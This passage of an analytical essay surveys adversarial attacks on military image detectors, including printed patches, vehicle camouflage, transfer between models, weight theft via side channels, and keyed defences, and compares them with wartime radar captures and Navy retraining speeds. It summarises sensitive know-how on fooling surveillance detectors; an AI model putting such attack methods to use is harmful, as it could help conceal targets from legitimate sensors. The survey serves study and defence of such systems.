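| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

On RAND's small photographs, an enemy who knew the architecture but had to collect his own data did nearly as well as one who had the weights. In this test he would have done much worse, and a pattern he made for visible light would have achieved almost nothing against an infrared detector. The comparison is not exact, because the camera changed along with the weights. An enemy with the right camera might train a better surrogate, and he could easily find vehicles of his own to film. But the test suggests that information about the sensor can be as valuable to him as information about the model.

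### Patterns made for one detector and tried on another

An attack designed for one detector can work about as well on another, but not on every one. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack on detectors that combine visible and infrared images of vehicles filmed from drones. A pattern made for one detector, YOLOv8, succeeded 89 per cent of the time against that detector, 91 per cent against a second and 59 per cent against a third. In the other pairings, success on a detector the attacker had not used ranged from 64 to 87 per cent. For some of these targets, an enemy would have gained very little by having the detector's weights.

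This attack also weakens one of RAND's reassurances. Zhang and colleagues had expected that combining sensors would defeat adversarial examples, which at that time worked on only one kind of sensor. But their proposed system also included radar and intercepted radio signals, which a printed pattern would not affect.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) likewise reports that camouflage also worked against detectors that were not used to design it. The camouflage reduced a standard measure of detection by at least 47 per cent on both overhead and ground-level pictures.

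Results from pedestrian and driving detectors are less favourable to the attacker. *AdvSerial* (2026) tests printed patterns made for YOLOv2, an older model, on three of its successors. With the best-known early patterns, the newer detectors still found more than 95 per cent of the people. The paper's own pattern, which was designed to transfer to other models, cut this to 64 per cent on one of the newer detectors, so it still failed most of the time. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) concerns camouflage meant to make a self-driving car misjudge another vehicle's position. On a detector it was not designed for, the camouflage shifted the apparent position by at most 13 centimetres. It may have transferred so badly because shifting a vehicle's apparent position is more delicate than hiding the vehicle.

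An owner who keeps his weights secret may therefore get a lot of protection or hardly any, and he can't easily tell which in advance. Published figures may also overstate how well attacks work, since researchers have little reason to publish an attack that fails. RAND's team could not reproduce some of the attacks they tried and suspected that the published examples were the most favourable.

### The Jeep in the desert

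An enemy who has the weights still has to get a pattern into the image. The TNO researchers added theirs digitally, so an enemy using their method would need to break into the camera or its link to the detector. RAND assumed that the enemy had to alter the object itself, and tested this with a Jeep, a drone and printed patches.

A photographer filmed the Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet as it drove around a property with dense foliage and open desert. The team attached patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead pictures. When they added the patches digitally to pictures from those sets, detection fell almost to zero.

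The printed patches were much less effective. At about 100 feet they caused errors, and in some frames the detectors identified the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly, and the patches stopped working. At four times the height, with the same lens, a patch covers a sixteenth as many pixels. The detectors could still find the Jeep when it appeared too small in the image for the patches to have any effect.

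RAND concluded that against aircraft at operational distances, an enemy might need patches the size of football fields. Patches that large could protect only something that stays in one place. RAND's conclusion extrapolates a long way from a test with one Jeep and one drone. The 100-foot limit also depends on the camera, because a lens with four times the magnification would show the patch at 400 feet as this one did at 100. The detectors were also working in unfamiliar conditions. None had a category for Jeeps, two had not been trained on desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even when it carried no patch.

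In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) obtained better results for the attacker, again with full knowledge of the detector. They compared a large printed sheet on a car's roof with printed strips on the ground around it. In digital tests the strips worked best, reducing the detector's confidence that an object was present by as much as 86 per cent. Outdoors the roof sheet worked better because it was more consistently visible to the camera. Simulating bad weather while calculating the patterns did not necessarily improve them. So even an attacker with a perfect copy of the detector could have chosen the wrong layout by relying on the digital tests.

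*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* ran a smaller physical test of its attack with a projector and 3D-printed models, including model cars, and the detector's confidence fell clearly. The test did not show how painted camouflage on a full-sized vehicle would look from an aircraft.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds?

RAND also argued that patches would fail on moving vehicles even if they worked almost perfectly. If a patch fools the detector in 99 frames out of 100, a detector running at 30 frames a second will still find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues thought this was enough for a well-designed program to track it.

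The arithmetic is right, but a note to the report says that it treats the errors in different frames as unrelated. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same view, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The TNO researchers used only every fifteenth frame to train their detectors because neighbouring frames contained no new information. If the view changes enough to matter only once every half-second or every second, the estimate looks very different:

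| Time between genuinely new views | Average wait for a detection | Chance of staying hidden for ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 3.3 seconds | 5% |
| Half a second | 50 seconds | 82% |
| One second | 100 seconds | 90% |

Real video would fall somewhere between these simple cases, and a vehicle that turns or passes under trees will show new views faster than one on a straight road. Clustered errors also have a disadvantage for the enemy, because when the patch fails, it may fail for 15 or 30 frames in a row, and a tracking program can use such a run better than a single frame. The 99 per cent was an assumption, and the Jeep's patches fell far short of it at most heights.

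### Would a real enemy do any of this?

Some researchers think the white-box norm has led the field to study imaginary attackers. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a published attack on a system that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who has the system's weights and knows much of the week's access log. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe about 140 entries, while even 30 per cent of the log is almost 25,000. Somebody in the hospital's IT department might have that much access, but could also bypass the system.

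Eykholt and colleagues also think the norm discourages useful defences. Reviewers expect a defence to protect an isolated model from an attacker who knows everything and can query it without limit. A real attacker has to explore the system first, and its owner can watch for strange queries, limit them and block the person making them. These precautions may stop many attacks, but a test that starts after the attacker has gained access doesn't measure their effect. Fenaux and colleagues similarly call white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems and consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat.

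In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among real attacks. A security company gave them access to the records of a system that recognises fake login pages from their appearance. In July 2022 the system marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been adversarial examples. A closer look at those 100 showed that the criminals had blurred or cropped company logos, changed the style of a company's name or left it out. Such tricks take little effort and require no knowledge of the model.

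The researchers concede that they could not prove how any particular page was made. Their method would also have missed a really successful adversarial example, because the system would have rated the page harmless with high confidence and the analysts would never have seen it. The German navy's investigators had a similar problem, since the best-hidden uses of decrypts left them the least evidence to find.

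RAND found a military example of crude methods beating a sophisticated one. Its team tested a program that identified speakers of Mandarin correctly 82 per cent of the time. An advanced adversarial attack reduced this to 70 per cent, while ordinary static reduced it to 56 per cent and a lower sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the attack's inventors had designed it to fool programs that transcribe speech rather than identify speakers. But it illustrates RAND's wider argument that an enemy who wants to hide something often has simpler and cheaper means than an adversarial example, such as throwing a net over a truck, which requires no knowledge of the detector.

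Defenders of the white-box norm can answer that they want to know whether a defence works, not predict what most attackers will do. Carlini and colleagues had seen many defences that seemed to work until somebody attacked them properly. Apruzzese and colleagues, who criticise the norm, accept that nobody can rule out a more powerful attacker in future. A government at war has more time, money and motive than a criminal with a fake login page. In 1939 German cryptologists knew of a weakness in their use of Enigma but doubted that the Poles could have done the work needed to exploit it.

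The critics' best examples also concern models that stay on their owner's computers. A hospital can watch who queries its system, and a company can limit how often anybody does. A detector aboard a drone or missile carries its weights into enemy territory. If the enemy recovers it and gets past any protection on the hardware, he can query it as often as he likes without the owner knowing. Van Lier and colleagues list reverse engineering of captured hardware, insiders and cyber theft among the ways an enemy could obtain a complete model. They consider a successful white-box attack unlikely because military systems have layers of security, but expect severe consequences if one happens.

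An enemy who captures a detector still has to make a pattern that works from above, at distances and angles he doesn't control, and put it on his vehicles. But the detector makes this easier to practise, because he can fly it over his own camouflage and see what it finds. He could improve a plain net or a decoy in the same way, without calculating any adversarial examples. The published experiments don't test this use of a captured detector, since they compare attackers who calculate patterns with more or less information. RAND recommended that the Defense Department measure the value of inside knowledge again on the models it uses, and an army that did so could include nets and decoys in the trial.

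## Can a detector have a key?

An army that loses a detector would like to do what a cipher clerk does after losing a machine, which is to change one small thing and carry on. A cipher's key makes that possible because:

1. it is small, often a single line on a printed list;
2. its owner picks it at random, and almost any choice works as well as another;
3. replacing it costs very little;
4. a soldier can destroy it in seconds;
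5. an enemy who has everything except the key can do very little.

Enigma's keys met the first four conditions. The Germans lost their secrets because they were wrong about the fifth.

Carlini and colleagues require any secret in a defence to be replaceable and safe from extraction by queries. Their example of a failure is a defence that adds the same hidden list of numbers to every set of scores a model produces. An attacker who can predict the scores for an easy picture can recover the secret by subtracting them from the scores he sees, just as a codebreaker could with the enciphered "regiment". Random numbers drawn afresh for every picture meet the requirement, even if the attacker knows how the defence draws them, because he can't use one draw to predict the next.

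A secret can pass this test and still protect nothing. Researchers check the fifth condition with an adaptive attack, in which the attacker gets everything except the secret and designs his attack for that particular defence.

### The weights and the data behind them

The weights fail the first three conditions. There are millions of them, and replacing them requires retraining. They are partly random because training usually starts from random numbers, so an owner who retrains on the same pictures gets different weights. But the enemy cares about the model's mistakes, and RAND's experiment suggests that those change much less. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) gives the general reason, that different models share a large part of their errors.

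Papernot also doubts that a secret model will stay secret. An insider may leak it, or someone who gets hold of a device may recover the model from its software. An attacker who sees only the model's answers can use them to train a surrogate, rather as Rejewski worked out Enigma's wiring from its output. The surrogate does not have to be exact, whereas Rejewski's reconstruction did.

Hardware leaks information too. The time and power a device needs to do arithmetic with its weights can depend on the numbers involved. Midnight Blue extracted the TETRA ciphers from a radio by timing its chip. In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026), an attacker trains image-recognition models to interpret the information a machine-learning chip leaks through its power consumption. The paper tests a defence that disturbs this information according to a fixed, public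 rule. At the defence's strongest setting, one of the attacker's models was right 45.5 per cent of the time, but this rose to 56.5 per cent after he retrained it on disturbed examples. The researchers call such a fixed rule obfuscation and expect a fresh secret pattern for each run to work better.

An owner can still make theft harder by storing the weights encrypted and having the device erase the encryption key when it crashes or somebody opens the case. If that works, the enemy gets a file he can't read. But the device has to decrypt the weights to use them, just as the TETRA radio had to decrypt its ciphers. A drone also has no crew to press a switch, so the erasure has to be automatic, and if the trigger is too sensitive, a hard landing will make the detector unusable.

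This encryption key meets all five conditions for keeping a file private, but it doesn't protect a model the enemy has already read. If he has extracted the weights from one drone, he still has an exact copy of the detector the other drones use, even after their weights are encrypted under a new key.

A password might stop an enemy from practising on a stolen copy of the detector. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) describes models that work properly only when the picture contains a particular pattern, which the rightful owner adds. In the paper's tests, an attacker who forged a pattern restored the accuracy to over 90 per cent. The researchers then trained the models with heavy noise, after which a forged pattern gave an accuracy of only about 15 per cent on one of them. But a working drone has to carry the pattern as well as the weights, so the enemy may capture both.

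The training data can stay at headquarters, which is an advantage. Papernot notes that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information about the data from the model itself, but an enemy can usually collect his own pictures. RAND repeated its test of the least informed attacker after heavily blurring the pictures he trained on, to imitate a different sensor or resolution. This weakened the attack only slightly, with the share of attacked pictures the model classified correctly rising from 18 to 20 per cent. The Dutch tests with infrared cameras suggest that having the wrong kind of sensor can weaken an attack much more. Even then, replacing the data after a leak would mean filming and labelling everything again.

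### Spare models on the shelf

The American services kept reserve sets of SIGABA rotors, and RAND tested the equivalent for a model. The owner splits his training data into several parts, trains a model on each, and deploys only one of the models. If he learns that an enemy has stolen its weights, he replaces it with another, and the enemy then has to attack a model he has never seen.

Zhang and colleagues compared three models, each trained on a third of the data, with one trained on all of it. Splitting the data was meant to prepare the owner for a theft that might not happen, but it weakened all three models from the start. Under attack by someone without inside knowledge, the single model still classified 18 per cent of the pictures correctly, while the other three managed 10 to 12 per cent, little or no better than guessing.

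RAND's other figures allow a rough estimate of when this would be worth doing. The single model kept 18 per cent accuracy if its weights were secret and 8 per cent if the enemy had them. A spare keeps about 11 per cent either way, provided the owner replaces a stolen model at once. The two plans break even when the enemy has the weights 70 per cent of the time:

0.3 × 18 + 0.7 × 8 = 11

Zhang and colleagues likewise advise shelving models only if the weights are very likely to be stolen. The comparison is artificial, since no army would field a model that was right 18 per cent of the time under attack. It also assumes that the owner of the single model never replaces it.

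He could also train every spare on all the data. The spares would stay accurate but share more of their mistakes, so an enemy who had studied one would be well prepared for the next. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found the same problem among models defended by purifiers, programs that try to clean an attack out of a picture before a classifier sees it. They prepared adversarial examples with one publicly available purifier, then tried them unchanged on others that filter, compress or regenerate the picture. The examples succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time on average, although no pixel had changed by more than 4/255 of the brightness range, or about 1.6 per cent.

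All the purifiers in these tests fed the same classifier, which must have helped attacks transfer between them. That can't be the whole explanation, because attacks prepared with weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones. Wang and colleagues warn that a defence that switches at random among several purifiers may fail, since one adversarial example can defeat most of them. They want designers to look for defences with different weaknesses. Models trained to do the same job tend to fail on the same inputs, whereas an enemy who had worked out the wiring of one set of rotors still had to work out the next.

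### A secret way of scrambling the picture

RAND also tried to conceal how the model receives its pictures by shuffling the pixels into an order that an enemy would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective, no matter how much the enemy knew about the model, but reduced the model's accuracy by 20 per cent. Accuracy fell because networks of this type recognise patterns among neighbouring pixels, and shuffling breaks up those patterns.

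A secret order of pixels closely resembles a cipher key, and researchers have tried several versions of the idea. The newest uses the secret in a separate alarm and does not change the model. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) round every brightness value in the picture to a prime number. A value of 0.38, for example, becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and a secret bit for that position determines whether it is rounded down or up. The program then finds the picture's nearest neighbours among stored examples twice, once by the model's internal description of the picture and once by the rounded values. An adversarial example tends to have the wrong neighbours in the first comparison but to move much less in the second, and this mismatch sets off the alarm.

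A colour photograph 32 pixels square has 3,072 brightness values, so the secret, with one bit for each, is 384 bytes long. The owner picks the bits at random. He could change them without changing the model's weights, but he would have to recompute the stored examples and probably retrain the small program that evaluates the mismatch. This nearly meets the first four conditions.

The evidence on the fifth is promising but thin. The alarm was right more than 95 per cent of the time against 12 of 13 standard attacks, and 86 per cent against the other, a blurring attack. Against adaptive attackers who knew how the system worked but not the bits, it was right 84 to 90 per cent of the time. Those are the inventors' own tests, and they don't show how much the bits contribute. Measuring that would require the same attack by somebody who had the bits. Even an alarm that is usually right can produce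 mostly false alarms. If it is wrong about one picture in ten, and one picture in 100 is adversarial, 1,000 pictures will produce nine true alarms and 99 false ones.

Earlier keyed defences also seemed to work until somebody found the right attack. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), by AprilPyone and Kiya, proposed scrambling the pixels within small blocks, which reduced accuracy only slightly. It reported that this method withstood three adaptive attacks, including one that used 30 guessed keys. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) still claimed that an attacker would get no useful information about the model while the key stayed secret.

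Later that year Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, broke the pixel-shuffling version completely. Their attacker had the weights, the training data and a full description of the method. He trained a substitute for the scrambling step without trying to find the key, adjusting it until the weights gave the right answers again. He then used the substitute and the weights together to prepare his adversarial examples. Because the weights had been trained on scrambled pictures, they contained enough information about the scrambling for him to get round it. RAND's assurance that shuffling works whatever the enemy knows therefore needs testing against this kind of attack, although RAND may have shuffled its pixels differently.

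Rusu and colleagues also proposed a defence of their own. It trains a tiny neural network to reproduce each picture and passes the network's internal values to the classifier in place of the pixels. A secret 64-bit number determines the random choices made during this training. The attack that had defeated pixel shuffling was less effective here. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each system classified correctly:

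| Defence | No attack | Attack with a limit on each pixel | Attack with a limit on the total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling pixels within blocks | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Rusu and colleagues' method | 93% | 35% | 61% |

So the key gave some protection. But an attacker without it still made the system misclassify most of the pictures under one of the two limits, and Rusu and colleagues did not claim that their classifier was robust.

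They also tried 100,000 random keys on the defended classifier. With a wrong key, it averaged about 30 per cent accuracy, compared with 93 per cent for the right key and 10 per cent for guessing. Cryptographers would reject a cipher if an enemy could read part of the message with a random wrong key. The owner can generate a new 64-bit key in an instant, but he then has to retrain the classifier, because its weights work properly only with the key they were trained on. The method also takes as much computing as running a very large classifier, even on pictures 32 pixels square.

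### A fresh draw for every picture

A defence that makes random choices as it runs avoids the retraining. It generates a new secret for every picture and deletes it afterwards, so an enemy who captures the device does not learn the next one. Of the candidates, this one best fits Carlini and colleagues' test.

The simplest versions randomly alter the scores a model reports, to confuse an attacker who is querying it. The attacker can submit the same picture many times and average the scores. With 100 queries, the random part of the average shrinks to a tenth of its size. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that an attack of this kind succeeded almost 80 per cent of the time against one earlier randomised defence and 70 per cent against two others. The paper's own method, which scales the scores by a random amount, cut the attacker's success by at least about 45 per cent.

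Three months later *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) reported a defence that did better than random scaling against two adaptive attacks. The researchers' explanation, which they do not claim to have proved, is that averaging removes random variation but not an error that always points the same way. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) rejected a randomised version of its method because the secret was too easy to extract. That version had two possible answers for any picture, so an attacker could repeat a query until he had seen both and then tell which one to follow.

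All these methods act on the scores after the model has calculated them. An enemy who has the weights can calculate the scores himself, so these methods would not help the owner of a captured detector.

Random choices at an earlier stage are harder to strip out. Some purifiers add noise to the picture and then remove it with an image-generating model, with different results each time. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that the random draw affected the cleaned picture about 170 times more than small changes to the input did. They separate the robustness that remains when the attacker knows the draw from the extra difficulty of attacking without knowing it. They also trace how estimates for the best-known purifier fell. Its inventors reported that a classifier using it had about 70.6 per cent accuracy under attack, but two later studies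 found about 46 per cent, and another measured 16.8 per cent once the attacker knew the draw.

By those figures, keeping the draw secret made a difference of about 30 percentage points. The draw behaved like a key, and Liu and Wei found that averaging over many draws did not fully cancel its effect. But even with the draw secret, more than half the pictures were misclassified. *TARO* (2026) reports that a different attack, which makes broad, smooth changes, caused two standard purifiers to get every picture wrong. The paper's own method held up substantially better, though the test used only 64 pictures.

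Some defences that survived adaptive attack depend more on training than on secrecy. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that models using filters trained to respond differently from one another were 48 to 57 per cent accurate against an attacker with full knowledge. A simpler version scored up to 76 per cent in ordinary tests but fell below 10 per cent when the attacker adapted. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), which tests an unusual type of network, compares random noise with adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples. Under the main white-box attack, adversarial training kept about 55 per cent accuracy on small photographs. Random noise always did worse under that attack, though it was often competitive under another. The attacker in the white-box test already has the model's weights, so adversarial training does not rely on keeping them secret.

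*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) advises designers to avoid randomness where they can. Randomness is often unnecessary, and it gives a persistent attacker a new chance with each attempt.

That argument applies to a criminal who needs to get only one message past a filter, but a truck hiding from a drone has to escape notice on every draw. If its camouflage works on 90 per cent of draws, the chance that it works on 30 in a row is about 4 per cent. Randomness could therefore be more useful in a military detector than the published tests suggest. But an enemy with a captured detector could test camouflage against thousands of draws and keep only the best. Camouflage that works on 99.9 per cent of draws has a 97 per cent chance of lasting through 30.

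### What the owner cannot choose

The table sets the candidates against the five conditions. The last column is for an enemy who has everything else.

| Candidate | Small? | Random? | Cheap to replace? | Easy to destroy or withhold? | Is the enemy helpless without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the cipher is sound |
| Weights | No | No | No | In principle | No |
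| Training data | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Spare models | No | Only in part | Quick to swap, costly to make | Yes | No |
| Secret scrambling | Yes | Yes | Not if the model needs retraining | In principle | No, in the versions others have attacked |
| Secret bits in an alarm | Yes | Yes | Probably | In principle | Not yet known |
| Fresh random draws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The candidates that most resemble a key in the first four columns have the least influence on what the detector recognises. This is probably not just an accident of the designs researchers have tried so far.

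A cipher's owner can choose his key at random because it only has to be the same for sender and receiver. It doesn't have to match anything in the world. The versions of "Hold the bridge" enciphered with the keys Champigny and Rouen differ at every letter, yet both are good encipherments. Knowing what a bridge looks like doesn't help an enemy decipher either one.

A detector's owner does not have this freedom. To find trucks, his model has to respond to wheels, shadows, hot engines and other things that distinguish a truck from a rock. The enemy can see these too, and usually knows his own trucks better than the detector's owner does. If two detectors each classify 95 per cent of the same pictures correctly, they must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 90 per cent of them, however differently their owners trained them. Any secret variation between them is limited to the remaining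 pictures.

Adversarial examples exploit a detector's mistakes, so in principle an owner could train a series of equally accurate detectors that each make different ones. Wang and colleagues call for something like this. So far, models have shared too many of their mistakes for this to work, and theory does not settle whether they must. Rusu and colleagues cite an argument that a classifier could be secure in the way a cipher is, with adversarial examples that exist but take too long to find, though they add that nobody knew how to build such a classifier for real images. Cryptography can also help the attacker. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) constructs an artificial learning task for which a transferable attack provably exists, using public-key encryption, in which anybody can encipher a message but only one person can read it.

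The order of events also matters. Papernot points out that an attacker has an easier job when the defender has to commit first. An army that changes its key every day makes the enemy start again each time, but the owner of a detector trains it and sends it out, and the enemy can then take his time over the paint. The only move the defender can make after the enemy has finished painting is a random draw.

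Even a detector with a perfect key could not see through a thick net, and it would still report a decoy that looked exactly like a truck, because the enemy would be changing what reaches the sensor and no secret inside the detector affects that. Secret keys can identify one's own side. A friendly aircraft can prove what it is by answering a coded challenge, much as radio operators did with NSA's Triton table, because it shares a secret with the station that sends the challenge. An enemy truck has no such secret, and its crew doesn't want it identified, so the detector has to rely on what the truck looks like.

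## How fast can a compromised detector be replaced?

After the loss of the *Pueblo*, the Americans changed their keys and went on using the same machines. An army that loses a detector has no key to change and must replace at least the weights, so a lot depends on how quickly it can notice the problem, train a new model and get it to its drones. Captured radars are a better guide to this than captured cipher machines, because a radar, like a detector, has to work on input from the outside world, which the enemy can change, while a cipher machine works on messages its owner writes.

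### Three captured radars

By 1941 the British knew that German radar was guiding night fighters and anti-aircraft guns to their bombers. One type, the Würzburg, used a dish about three metres across to locate aircraft precisely at short range. On the night of 27 February 1942, British paratroopers landed near a Würzburg at Bruneval, on the French coast. An air force technician and several engineers took the set apart under fire, and the raiders brought the main pieces and a captured German operator back to Britain by sea.

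British scientists found that the Germans could tune the Würzburg over a wide range of frequencies, so a jammer that transmitted on one frequency would not work against it for long. They concluded that bombers would have to use Window, a recent British invention in which aircraft dropped clouds of thin metallised strips. A strip reflects radar best when it is about half a wavelength long. The Würzburg worked at about 560 megahertz, a wavelength of 54 centimetres, so the strips had to be about 27 centimetres long. A few falling bundles looked much like a group of bombers on the operator's screen.

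The Royal Air Force did not use Window until 24 July 1943, 17 months after the raid, because the British expected the Germans to copy it. That night it blinded the radars around Hamburg. Later that year, Allied bombers began to carry Carpet, a jammer that crews could tune to the frequencies of particular Würzburgs.

The Germans knew about the Bruneval raid immediately but could do little about it. They put barbed wire around their other radar stations, which made the stations easier to spot from the air. They eventually built more than 4,000 Würzburgs, far too many to replace quickly. After Hamburg they added circuits that used speed to tell aircraft from drifting strips.

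The Germans, in turn, found an H2S radar in a British Stirling bomber that crashed near Rotterdam on the night of 2 February 1943. H2S mapped the ground below the aircraft, and the British had first used it over Germany only three nights earlier. It contained a cavity magnetron, which generated strong pulses at a wavelength of about nine centimetres, much shorter than German radars used. British officials had argued about whether to risk the magnetron over enemy territory, because its solid copper block was very hard to destroy with a small explosive charge. This set helped persuade Maertens that radar, not a broken Enigma, explained the U-boats' troubles.

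By that autumn the Germans had Naxos, a receiver that detected H2S transmissions, so a bomber crew that navigated by the radar also gave away its position. Copying H2S took much longer. The electronics company Telefunken had orders to build six replicas, but a night-fighter radar based on the magnetron did not enter service until April 1945, 26 months after the crash, and only about 25 were used.

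The third capture happened by accident early on 13 July 1944, when the crew of a Ju 88 night fighter got lost and landed at Woodbridge, in Suffolk, thinking it was a German airfield. Their aircraft carried a newer radar, the SN-2, which the Germans had rushed into service after Hamburg. It used a wavelength of more than three metres, so the British would have needed strips about 1.7 metres long to confuse it. The aircraft also carried Flensburg, a receiver that homed in on Monica, the tail radar that warned British bomber crews of approaching fighters.

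Since the spring, German fighters had been using Flensburg to follow Monica's signals to the aircraft it was supposed to protect. The British had no proof of this until a German navigator's mistake gave it to them. Within weeks they were dropping longer strips and had ordered Monica's removal.

| Captured radar | What the captors learned | What they did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Würzburg, February 1942 | Its frequencies and how widely it could be tuned | Window after 17 months, then Carpet |
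| H2S, February 1943 | That it used a magnetron, and its wavelength | Naxos within months, a comparable radar after 26 |
| SN-2 and Flensburg, July 1944 | The SN-2's wavelength, and that Flensburg homed on Monica | Longer Window and no more Monica within weeks |

The fastest responses involved cutting strips to a new length or removing a box from an aircraft. New equipment took months or years. Similarly, a detector's owner can replace its software much more quickly than its camera.

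### Settings held back for war

A radar's owner can change some of its settings, including the frequency and the timing of the pulses. An enemy can learn these settings by recording the transmissions, so he doesn't have to steal them. In peacetime, ships, aircraft and satellites record the signals of foreign radars, and engineers use the recordings to program jammers and warning receivers.

Armed forces therefore keep some settings, called wartime reserve modes, out of use until a war. A radar might have a band of frequencies, a pattern of pulses or a way of processing echoes that its operators never use where somebody could be listening. When the war starts, they switch to it, and the enemy's equipment may fail to recognise the radar or may jam the wrong signal. The British held back Window in a similar way. The Germans had invented the same thing, and they too were afraid to use it first.

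A reserve mode is probably the closest thing a sensor has to a cipher key. It can be small, and an operator can switch to it in seconds. But a cipher clerk can use a key without revealing it or the next day's key, while a reserve mode starts to lose its value with its first transmission. A radar also has only a limited number of these modes. An enemy who captures the radar may find its other reserve modes in the software, or work out from the antenna and transmitter which frequencies it could use. Keeping a mode secret also makes it harder to test and to practise with.

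The owner also cannot choose the settings at random, because the pulses still have to travel through the air, bounce off an aircraft and return to the antenna. If a Würzburg's operator retuned from 560 to 540 megahertz, he might escape a jammer set to the old frequency, but the old Window strips would work almost as well, because the ideal strip length would increase only from 26.8 to 27.8 centimetres.

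A detector that works from photographs sends out no signal for the enemy to record, so the enemy learns about it mainly by capturing one or watching what it attacks. An army could therefore keep a spare model at headquarters and install it only when war began, so that a drone lost in peacetime would not contain it. The spare would still have to make different mistakes from the model it replaces. A different kind of sensor would help, but the drone would have to carry that sensor from the start, and an enemy who captured the drone could see it.

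### From six months to six days

Zhang and colleagues at RAND take the wartime contest over radar as their model for defending a detector. They think the side that won each round was the one that was quicker to recognise that the enemy had beaten a device, withdraw it and issue something else. Their estimates for a military AI system under attack are:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice that the enemy is deceiving the system | Highly variable, depending on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts |
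| Develop a software fix or a new procedure | Days to weeks |
| Send out the software | Hours |
| Train people in the changes | Weeks |

These are estimates, and in 2022 they were optimistic for at least one system already in use. The US Navy uses underwater drones to search the seabed for mines, with models that recognise targets in sonar images and photographs. Updating these models took about six months before the Navy reorganised the work.

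The reorganisation was called Project AMMO, short for Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations. It began in 2022 as a joint effort with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Companies supplied software to retrain the models, fit them onto the drones' small computers and monitor their performance. According to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*, the Navy used the new tools in an exercise in the autumn of 2023 and cut the time for an update by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days. Verdict quotes a Navy commander who said the new models had also been trained on a wider range of threats.

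In April 2025, Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that Domino Data Lab, the company that ties the project's tools together, had received a new award and that the work was expanding beyond mines. A year later, during the conflict with Iran, the Navy gave Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Thomas Robinson, the company's chief operating officer, said in Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz within a week, rather than the year it would once have taken.

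The published figures differ slightly. Domino's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* counts two stages, with retraining cut from 12 months to six days and installation on the drones cut from six months to six days. If one stage follows the other, an update takes 12 days. Latent AI, which adapts the models to the drones' hardware, claims an 18-fold reduction, which would turn six months into about ten days. These differences are small compared with the original six months or a year. But the figures come from the companies that sell the software and the office that ran the project, and the Navy did not immediately comment on Robinson's claim. It is also unclear whether the figures include the time needed to collect sonar images of a new mine. Training a model to detect Iranian mines, for example, requires such images or at least good imitations.

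Underwater drones are also easy to update because their crews normally recover them after a mission. Small attack drones are harder to keep from the enemy. Both sides in Ukraine have lost enormous numbers of them, so an enemy there could expect to find a copy of any new model soon after it reached the front.

The Navy's figures cover only the second and third rows of RAND's table. The next table shows how much updating faster would shorten the whole period in which the enemy can exploit a weakness. Its figures for the time taken to notice the weakness are invented.

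| Time to notice | Total with a six-month update | Total with a six-day update | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 185 days | 11 days | 94% |
| 90 days | 270 days | 96 days | 64% |
| One year | 545 days | 371 days | 32% |

Losing a whole drone is at least easy to notice. In 2026 Iranian forces recovered a Dive-LD, an American underwater drone that had broken down and been left "dead in the water". Outlook India's *Iran Captures US Underwater Drone, Likely To Reverse Engineer It* quotes a US Navy captain as saying that the drone was an older version with no classified sonar or radar and had collected no sensitive data. In Arab News' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*, the analyst Bryan Clark expected Iranian engineers to be able to copy the mechanical parts, but said that the software had built-in defences. Neither is reported to have said whether the drone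 carried a model for recognising mines. If it did, the Navy could start replacing that model without waiting to find out whether the software's defences had held.

### What retraining repaired in RAND's radar images

RAND tested a fix for a trick much like Window. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes an aircraft collects along its path into a picture of the ground. It works at night and through some vegetation, but people need special training to read the pictures, so reading them is an obvious job for a detector.

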